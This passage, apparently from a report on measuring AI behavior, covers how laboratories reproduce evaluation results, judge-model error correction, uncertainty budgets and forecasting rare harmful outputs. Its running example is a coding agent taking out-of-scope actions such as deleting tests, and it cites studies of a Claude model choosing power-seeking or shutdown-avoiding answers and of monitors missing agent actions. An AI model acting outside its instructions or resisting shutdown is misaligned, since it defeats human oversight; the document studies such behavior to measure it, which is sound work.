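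People will sometimes disagree about whether a change made a model worse. Chen and colleagues found that the share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21 to 5 percent between March and June 2023. By their rule this was an improvement, because they had chosen questions that a model was not supposed to answer directly. Over the same period, the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 98 to 22 percent. That change is much larger and just as certain, but whether it is a fault depends on whether a model should give its opinion when asked.

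## Whether two laboratories would get the same result

A hospital choosing between two coding agents may find that each vendor hired a different laboratory to test its product. If one laboratory reports out-of-scope actions in 1 percent of tasks and the other in 3 percent, the hospital can't tell whether the agents behave differently or the laboratories only measured them differently.

Industries that buy and sell on test results deal with this problem through interlaboratory comparisons. An organizer sends samples of the same material to several laboratories, which follow the same written method and report back without seeing one another's results. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, explains how to analyze the results. It divides their scatter into two parts:

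s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, which measures the scatter of results within one laboratory, and s_L measures the scatter between laboratories. Together they give s_R, the reproducibility standard deviation.

### Five laboratories and one agent

Suppose five laboratories each run protocol P once on the same coding agent and report rates of 1.0, 1.4, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.5 percent. In earlier repeats, each laboratory found a repeatability standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard deviation of the five rates is about 1.05 points, three and a half times as large. Because each rate comes from a single run, that standard deviation includes variation both within and between laboratories and is an estimate of s_R. The part due to differences between laboratories is √(1.05² − 0.3²), or about 1.0 point.

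Two results differ by less than 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard deviations 95 percent of the time. That limit is about 0.8 points when one laboratory repeats its own test and 2.9 points when two different laboratories run it. The hospital's two reports, 1 percent and 3 percent, are 2 points apart, so they could easily describe the same agent.

Even if every laboratory averaged 100 runs, which would cut the scatter in each one's average to 0.03 points, the laboratories would still differ by about as much as before. Including more laboratories would give a better estimate of how large the differences between them are. With only five, a 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.05 points runs from about 0.6 to 3.0.

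The example is invented, but a single team can repeat its own results about this closely. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), one team ran a small coding agent on the same 128 tasks in two sessions, with four attempts at each task per session. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. Both sessions used the same tasks, software and job queue, all of which a second laboratory might have set up differently.

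### The same model on different machines

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. The AI company Thinking Machines describes a test of this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

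The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. A typical computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, but if two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. When Thinking Machines made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42.

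Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on test scores by running four models at temperature zero in 12 setups, which combined two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, equivalent to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviations for the four models were between 0.8 and 1.6 points. With 32-bit numbers, they fell to 0.23 points or less on the larger set and practically to zero on AIME'24, although 32-bit arithmetic takes about twice the memory and time.

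Yuan and colleagues also tested the models at a temperature of 0.7, averaging 64 runs for each AIME'24 problem. In the 16-bit format, the averages had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.9 points across six setups. The researchers attribute this variation largely to numerical precision, but chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points in a test of that size, and one model varied more with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. The machines may have contributed very little to the variation.

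Averaging is the better remedy for the coding agent, because the laboratory wants to know how often the agent goes outside its instructions under stated settings. Identical runs would show only one of the many things the agent might do on each task. Exact repetition is more useful for finding out why two laboratories disagree, since it lets them rule out the hardware as the cause. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes exact repetition easier. With it, a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, give exactly the same results on three types of Nvidia chip, though other parts of the model could still differ.

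Cooper and colleagues also found differences that, from the answers alone, could have been mistaken for an effect of the hardware. The template that prepares prompts for Llama 3.2 inserts the day's date, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, different chips received different prompts. The answers then differed on up to 37.6 percent of the prompts where they would otherwise have matched.

### Three laboratories and one open model

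Joint tests by a network of government institutes are the closest thing to an interlaboratory comparison of AI models. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

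The first exercise came closest to the ISO model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, in October and November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The three institutes' results can be compared on two of the tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that have no answer. The last row of the table gives the standard deviation of the three results.

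| Institute | GSM8K, first result (%) | GSM8K, after correction (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each GSM8K question, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than six points. The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways and that their limits on answer length differed. Correcting these differences reduced the standard deviation of the results from 3.4 to 0.9 points, not much more than the uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.6 points that the American and British institutes gave for their own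 results.

This is encouraging, but the teams knew one another's results when they looked for the errors. People who know what answer to expect tend to stop looking for errors once they get it. In a blind comparison, Singapore would have reported 89.9 percent and perhaps never found its errors. The institutes recognized this problem and suggested that future participants register their methods in advance.

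The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. The British and American results differed by 9.4 points, although each institute put its own uncertainty at 0.4 points or less. Neither institute made a mistake, since they were measuring the same model under different instructions. A reader who saw only "SQuAD2.0" beside each number could not have known that the instructions differed.

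Wording can affect scores even when nobody is trying to improve them. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how inventively models describe alien creatures, warns users to keep its exact prompt and not to compare scores from different wordings. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two ideas from psychological testing. "Sampling stability" is how closely a model's choices agree when it gets the same prompt again. "Perturbation stability" is how closely they agree when someone changes details that shouldn't matter, which a laboratory can't measure if it only repeats its own prompt.

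### When the model is an agent

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, compared safety across languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same nine members, without the United States, tested agents in a third exercise later that year. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

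One half of the third exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes translated tasks or classified what the agents had done. In the other half, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office each tested hacking ability. All three started with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each institute then varied different settings to find out which ones mattered.

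This was a sensible way to share the work, but it provides little evidence about whether laboratories agree. The statistical model that best fitted the hacking results had terms for the agent, the task, the tools, the prompt, the token limit and the temperature, but none for the laboratory. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's part in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise were also the ones that ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and tools for the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any of the three. A laboratory that classifies another's records can check the classifications but can't find faults in how the other ran the test.

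The hacking tests did identify several conditions that a protocol would need to fix. Changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and neither did doubling the token limit. Temperature mattered for only one of the two agents. The average score of "Model E" on one set of tasks fell by 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while "Model F" hardly changed. Seah and colleagues think this was because Model F's other sampling settings already excluded unlikely tokens. A protocol that fixed the temperature and left those settings open could therefore still produce different results. (In their list of key findings, they name the two models the other way round, so a laboratory that relied on the list would adjust the wrong one.)

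The agents' computers caused more trouble. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. In another, which both agents failed every time, an agent couldn't download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A laboratory with a different network connection might have recorded a success. The agents might well have solved these tasks some other way, which makes abnormal behavior harder to measure. If the permitted method doesn't work, an agent may try one that its instructions don't allow, and a laboratory whose computers have more faults would then record more abnormal behavior from the same agent.

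### The judge

In the fraud and leakage tests, people and two judge models separately decided whether each agent had acted safely. UK AISI's summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that the judges' average disagreement with people was about 23 and 28 percent. Disagreement varied by language, from 15 to 36 percent for one judge and from 23 to 41 percent for the other. Both judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

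Some of these disagreements came from plain mistakes. For example, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. Other disagreements depended on where to draw the line. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human reviewers counted this as a failure because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were much more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to classify.

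Newer judge models do better, at least on some tasks. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' social behavior, the judge model scored 273 recorded episodes twice and reached the same outcome for each episode both times. It still differed from the majority of three people on about 10 percent of the items sampled, roughly as often as the people differed from one another.

A laboratory might choose a less accurate judge because its results are more repeatable. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a judge scored 400 pieces of code five times with extra reasoning and five times without. Its verdicts varied less without the extra reasoning, but the study did not compare the accuracy of the two settings.

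When a behavior is rare, small differences between judges have a large effect on the measured rate. Suppose two laboratories test an agent that goes outside its instructions in 2 percent of tasks, and both judges catch every case. If one judge also wrongly flags 1 percent of the tasks in which the agent followed its instructions, and the other wrongly flags 3 percent, the laboratories will report rates of about 3 and 5 percent. Judges that are right at least 97 percent of the time could therefore produce nearly all the disagreement between the five invented laboratories.

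### A model that changes between tests

The institutes in the first exercise could download Llama's weights, so in principle they could all test exactly the same model. Laboratories that test a hosted model can't be sure of this, and some of their disagreement may come from the silent changes and altered copies described earlier.

The two laboratories can reduce the risk that the model changes between their tests by asking for a dated version, testing in the same week, and running a one-token test at the beginning and end. A dispute that arises after the developer has withdrawn the model may be impossible to resolve.

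### Agents that fail differently each time

Two laboratories could also agree on the rate and disagree about which tasks produced it. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 leading models, running each task five times. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the agency in March, reports that the same agent frequently got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Agents often coped well with real faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of tests.

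The pattern of failures affects how well a laboratory can repeat its results. Suppose one agent deletes a test in the same five of 200 tasks on every run, and another has a 2.5 percent chance of doing so in any task. Both delete tests in an average of 2.5 percent of tasks, but the first agent's rate is the same on every run, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Programmers can also do more about the first agent, because they can find out what the five tasks have in common.

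Most agents probably fall in between. Over eight runs, the agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* always failed 83 of its 128 tasks and always solved 10, so only 35 had mixed outcomes. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), 80 percent of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three repeats. The models' overall scores were still almost the same each time, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between repeats. An agent's average score can therefore be very stable even when its result on a particular task is unpredictable.

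Laboratories also have to agree on how to combine repeated attempts. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The same five models averaged 86 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related questions.

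Most of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 3 percent chance of error on each answer will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score is still more informative for someone who will use the model every day. But two laboratories, each using a different rule, could correctly report 97 and 86 percent for the same model.

The effect on a rate of abnormal behavior can be far larger. If a laboratory runs each of the 200 tasks ten times and counts a task when any run contains an out-of-scope action, the rate stays at 2.5 percent for the agent that always fails the same five tasks but rises to about 22 percent (1 − 0.975¹⁰) for the agent that fails at random.

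### How much a standard could fix

A committee can remove many of these disagreements by making Protocol P more detailed. The protocol could specify the exact text the model receives (including any date), every sampling setting, the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. It could supply the agent's software and the computer environment as a single package, and require laboratories to confirm that every task can be completed before testing a model. It should name a fixed version of the judge model, preferably one that anyone can download and keep. These changes require no new science, and the GSM8K results suggest that they would work.

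The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun to write such rules. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2, advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way. Its advice on prompts and settings is more flexible. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to the model, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. An evaluator measuring abnormal behavior usually wants to know what a model does under given conditions, so the case for giving every model the same prompt is stronger. But the document doesn't cover tests of agents or "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A test that measures the rate of out-of-scope actions is both, so the document doesn't cover it.

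A single fixed prompt would hide the sensitivity to wording that the Princeton researchers found. Five laboratories could agree perfectly on a rate that applies only to that prompt. The committee could instead write 20 versions of each instruction, have every laboratory use all of them, and publish the spread of the results along with the average. This would make the test more expensive, but the result would depend less on how one person phrased a request.

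Laboratories could still get different results because of chance, because a developer changed a hosted model without telling anyone, or because people reading the records disagreed about doubtful cases. A shared judge would make the laboratories agree about the library upgrade, but they would all repeat its mistakes. They could find those mistakes only with the classified records proposed earlier for calibrating judges.

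If the fixed conditions cut the scatter between the five laboratories from 1.0 point to 0.3, about the same as the scatter within each, the reproducibility standard deviation would be √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42 points. Two laboratories could still differ by 1.2 points. That would be a large improvement, but a buyer and a seller who hired different laboratories could still disagree about a contract with a one-point limit. It would be better for one laboratory to test both versions of the agent. If its judge is too strict, the error will probably raise both rates by about the same amount and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

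## How uncertain a measured rate of abnormal behavior is

Suppose a laboratory runs a coding agent 2,000 times and gives a judge model the transcripts, which record what the agent did. The judge flags 40 transcripts as containing an out-of-scope action, a rate of 2.0 percent. To report this rate as a measurement, the laboratory has to state the uncertainty and explain where it came from. JCGM calls such a statement an uncertainty budget. It lists the components of the uncertainty and how the laboratory calculated and combined them.

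An uncertainty budget for the agent is harder to draw up than the three-line budget for the baker's flour, and even its simplest line can be wrong by a factor of two.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

If the 2,000 transcripts were independent of one another, the standard uncertainty due to chance would be

u = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000)

or about 0.31 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 0.6 points.

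But suppose the laboratory wrote only 200 scenarios and ran each of them ten times. An agent that goes outside its instructions in one run of a scenario is more likely to do so in the other nine, because it meets the same temptation each time. The laboratory therefore learns less from a second run of an old scenario than from the first run of a new one. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which was the denominator in Kohli's formula for the effective number of independent models:

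D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, D is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The variance is 3.7 times what the simple formula gives, so the interval is √3.7, or 1.9, times as wide, which makes it plus or minus 1.2 points. The 2,000 transcripts give about as much precision as 540 independent ones.

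The correlation depends on how the agent fails. If all 40 flags came from four scenarios the agent failed on every run, ρ would be 1 and the interval would be plus or minus 1.9 points, the same as for 200 single runs. If the agent failed at random, ρ would be zero and the first calculation would be right. The laboratory can estimate ρ from its own transcripts, so it should include it.

If runs of the same scenario are highly correlated, the agency can't narrow the interval much by adding more runs of each. Running each scenario 100 times would shrink the interval only from 1.2 points to 1.1, and would take ten times as many runs. Running 2,000 different scenarios once each would shrink it to 0.6 points, but someone would have to write another 1,800 scenarios.

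Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, applied this reasoning to tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and calculates how much the score might have differed with another draw. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one, so the test's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the same correction multiplied the standard error by 1.88. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the invented figure of 0.3 is plausible.

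Miller also shows that a tester can compare two models more precisely, if both have taken the same test, by subtracting their scores question by question and calculating the uncertainty of the differences. When the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.) For a buyer comparing two versions of the coding agent, each with an interval of 1.2 points, the interval for the difference would fall from about 1.7 points to 1.2, which is still more than the contract's one-point limit.

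Miller advises against lowering the agent's temperature to make its runs agree, because this changes the behavior being measured and may not reduce the uncertainty. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance was above 50 percent and always gets it wrong otherwise. The runs then agree perfectly, but the variance between questions triples.

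### The scenarios in the test and others like them

The interval of 1.2 points applies when the measured rate is used to estimate behavior in scenarios the laboratory didn't write. If the rate is meant to describe only these 200 scenarios, their selection adds no uncertainty. The only chance variation is then between runs of the same scenario, and the interval is about 0.5 points. Because the same 40 flags support both intervals, a laboratory that reports only one has to explain which scenarios it covers.

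In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that might have been included. Evaluators often publish a single percentage without saying which they mean.

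Keller and colleagues propose analyzing results with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper about environmental reporting in AI research, used a model of this type to compare language models' yes-or-no answers to questions about 200 papers. It has the form

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βᵢ + γⱼ + rₖ

where p is the probability of a "yes". The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so the terms on the right can be added without producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The intercept α sets the general level, βᵢ is the effect of language model i, and γⱼ is the effect of question j. These are fixed effects, one number for each model or question. The last term, rₖ, is the random effect of paper k. The analyst assumes that the papers' effects come from a normal distribution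 with a mean of zero, and estimates how widely they spread. This is what makes the model "mixed".

For the coding agent, p would be the probability of an out-of-scope action and rₖ the effect of the scenario. Suppose the rate in a typical scenario is 2 percent, a log-odds of about −3.9. An effect of +2 would raise the rate to 13 percent, and an effect of −2 would lower it to 0.3 percent. If the standard deviation of these effects were 2, the average rate over all scenarios would be about 7 percent, because the bad scenarios raise the average far more than the good ones lower it. A laboratory that quoted the rate in a typical scenario would therefore report 2 percent for an agent that misbehaves about 7 percent of the time.

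NIST's *New Report* summarizes the results of applying these methods to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The simplest method treats each question as one observation and divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this method's intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts the choice of questions as random variation. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid but wider than necessary. Running each question several times narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further, while the accuracy estimates stayed about the same. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

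The GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, solving word problems about tables of data and judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on repeats of the same question in the word problems than in the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. For a coding agent, the same analysis would show whether a few scenarios account for most of the abnormal behavior.

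NIST acknowledges that the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, although the GLMM provides some ways to check them. These assumptions would probably matter more for abnormal behavior than for test scores. If only a dozen of 200 scenarios ever produce an out-of-scope action, it is hard to tell from the data whether the scenarios' effects follow a normal distribution. The three benchmarks also have answer keys, whereas most tests of an agent's behavior need a judge model to mark the results.

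### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of abnormal transcripts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of ordinary transcripts that it passes. The rate it reports mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

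true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected rate is 0.01 / 0.79, or 1.3 percent. If the specificity is 0.98, the corrected rate is zero, because a judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of ordinary transcripts would produce 40 flags from an agent that never misbehaved. At 0.97 the corrected rate is negative, which is a sign that the laboratory's specificity figure doesn't apply to these transcripts or that the judge happened to raise fewer false flags than expected.

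The laboratory has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have already classified, and these estimates are uncertain too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this in the variance of the corrected rate:

u² = [u_p² + (1 − θ)² × S₀(1 − S₀)/m₀ + θ² × S₁(1 − S₁)/m₁] / (S₁ + S₀ − 1)²

Here θ is the corrected rate and u_p is the sampling uncertainty of the observed rate. S₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ ordinary transcripts, and S₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ abnormal ones. Lee and colleagues' formula for u_p assumes independent transcripts, so the laboratory should instead use its own larger figure of 0.60 points, which includes the design effect.

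Suppose people classified 500 ordinary transcripts, of which the judge wrongly flagged five, and 100 abnormal ones, of which it missed 20. The budget for the corrected rate of 1.3 percent is then:

| Source of uncertainty | Evidence | Standard uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenarios and variation between runs | 200 scenarios, ten runs each | 0.76 |
| The judge's false alarms | 5 in 500 ordinary transcripts | 0.56 |
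| The judge's misses | 20 in 100 abnormal transcripts | 0.06 |
| Combined | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.95 |

The 95 percent interval is 1.3 percent plus or minus 1.9 points. Since a rate can't be negative, the laboratory has shown only that the rate is between zero and about 3.1 percent. Differences between laboratories would widen this range.

False alarms matter far more than misses because nearly all the transcripts are ordinary. The formula multiplies the variance of the specificity by (1 − θ)², about 0.97, and the variance of the sensitivity by θ², about 0.00016. If the judge had wrongly flagged ten of the 500 ordinary transcripts instead of five, the corrected rate would have been zero. Lee and colleagues recommend classifying a small pilot sample first, then using the results to decide how many transcripts of each type to add. In this case, almost all the added transcripts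 should be ordinary.

For a rare behavior, having people read the 40 flagged transcripts would take even less work. If the judge is as good as the laboratory thinks, about 20 of them are false alarms, which the reviewers would remove. The laboratory would then divide the remaining 20 by the sensitivity of 0.80 to account for cases the judge missed. This gives about 25 cases, or again about 1.3 percent. The review removes the uncertainty about false alarms and, under the same assumptions about correlation, narrows the interval to plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. This works only if the protocol settles doubtful cases such as the library upgrade.

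### Judges that treat two models differently

When one laboratory tests two versions of an agent, the judge's mistakes cancel only if the judge makes them at the same rate on both. Suppose each version goes outside its instructions in 1.3 percent of runs, but the judge's specificity is 0.99 on the old version and 0.98 on the new one. The judge will report 2.0 percent for the old version and 3.0 percent for the new, a one-point rise even though the true rate is the same. Correcting both rates with the old version's specificity increases this false difference to 1.3 points, because the new version's corrected rate is 2.5 percent.

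*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this problem on real models. Two judge models graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. The paper measured each judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, so a low J magnifies any error in the numerator.

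In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points, so an evaluator would have confidently named the wrong model as more accurate. Using separate error rates for each model moved the estimate close to zero, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

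A judge with a J of 0.09 is nearly useless, and a laboratory that checked would not have used it. The results in mathematics are more worrying because the judges were better, with J between 0.40 and 0.67. The two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

The method that performed best, PPI++, starts with people's classifications of a sample of answers from each model and uses the judge only to refine the result. If the judge is poor, the method gives it little weight. It still overestimated Gemma's lead in biology, putting it at about 14 points. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J between models, and make weaker claims when these figures look bad.

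Two versions of one coding agent are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so using the same judge for both would be less of a problem. But a new version might describe its actions differently, which could affect how the judge classifies them. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. A buyer should therefore ask for a sample of classified transcripts from both versions.

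The choice of judge also affects the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using several wordings of the instructions. He used a mixed model to divide the variance in the overall result among the item, the wording, the temperature, the judge and their combinations. Average differences between the judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance, their disagreements about particular items for 17 percent, and differences in how the wording affected each judge for 12 percent. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5 percent.

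Standard errors that ignored these sources were 53 to 70 percent too small in Messing's safety and political examples. When he compared chatbots' answers using one judge and one wording, collecting more data made the problem worse because the intervals narrowed around that judge's opinion. At 2,000 comparisons, his 95 percent intervals contained the whole panel's average verdict only 78 percent of the time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that when judges favor particular systems, only adding judges reduces the resulting variance, and adding items does not.

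With three judges, Messing can't estimate very precisely how much judges in general differ, but the direction of the result is hard to dispute. Whether this spread belongs in the uncertainty budget depends on how the measurand is defined. If protocol P names one judge model, the measurand is the rate that judge would find, and disagreement with other judges is no more an error than the difference between two Rockwell hardness scales. That disagreement does add uncertainty if someone replaces the judge or reads the result as the rate that people would have found.

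### Behavior too rare to appear in the test

Now suppose the laboratory finds no out-of-scope actions in 2,000 independent runs. To put an upper bound on the true rate, it looks for the rate p at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n runs is abnormal, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of abnormal behavior is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For a small p, the natural logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. With 2,000 runs, the upper bound is about 0.15 percent. If the judge misses a fifth of abnormal transcripts, the bound rises to about 0.19 percent. If instead the 2,000 runs were ten runs each of 200 scenarios, and each scenario always turned out the same way, the effective n would be 200 and the bound would be about 1.5 percent.

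To show that a behavior occurs less than once in a million runs, the laboratory would need three million runs in which it never occurs. Developers would like to know about even rarer behavior, because customers send the leading models billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such behavior from a much smaller test.

Their method uses information that a simple count throws away. A prompt that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one in every thousand tries. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and estimate it for every prompt in the test. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. They convert each probability p to a score:

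ψ = −log(−log p)

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for floods and other record events, the highest values in many distributions follow a simple pattern. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern in which the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

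Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing the behavior, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 percent chance. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the figure by two-thirds. If that pattern continues, the figure falls to 3.1 for one prompt in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5 and 13 percent. The laboratory would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behavior about 13 percent of the time, although it never tested a prompt with a rate nearly that high.

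Jones and colleagues tested the method by generating up to 100,000 prompts, making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and comparing the forecasts with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. On requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of the worst prompt's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low in 72 percent. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

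Researchers gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and tested whether it would choose answers that sought power or avoided being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points on the questions that matter most, where the model had never favored the bad answer during the test. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when given a programmer's tools.

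The method assumes that customers' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from each failure violates this assumption, as does a customer who finds a new use for the model. The line depends on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can tilt it. Most of the misuse experiments tracked the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

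In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) present a way to estimate the rate of harmful answers with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than straightforward counting. The technique requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions and fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

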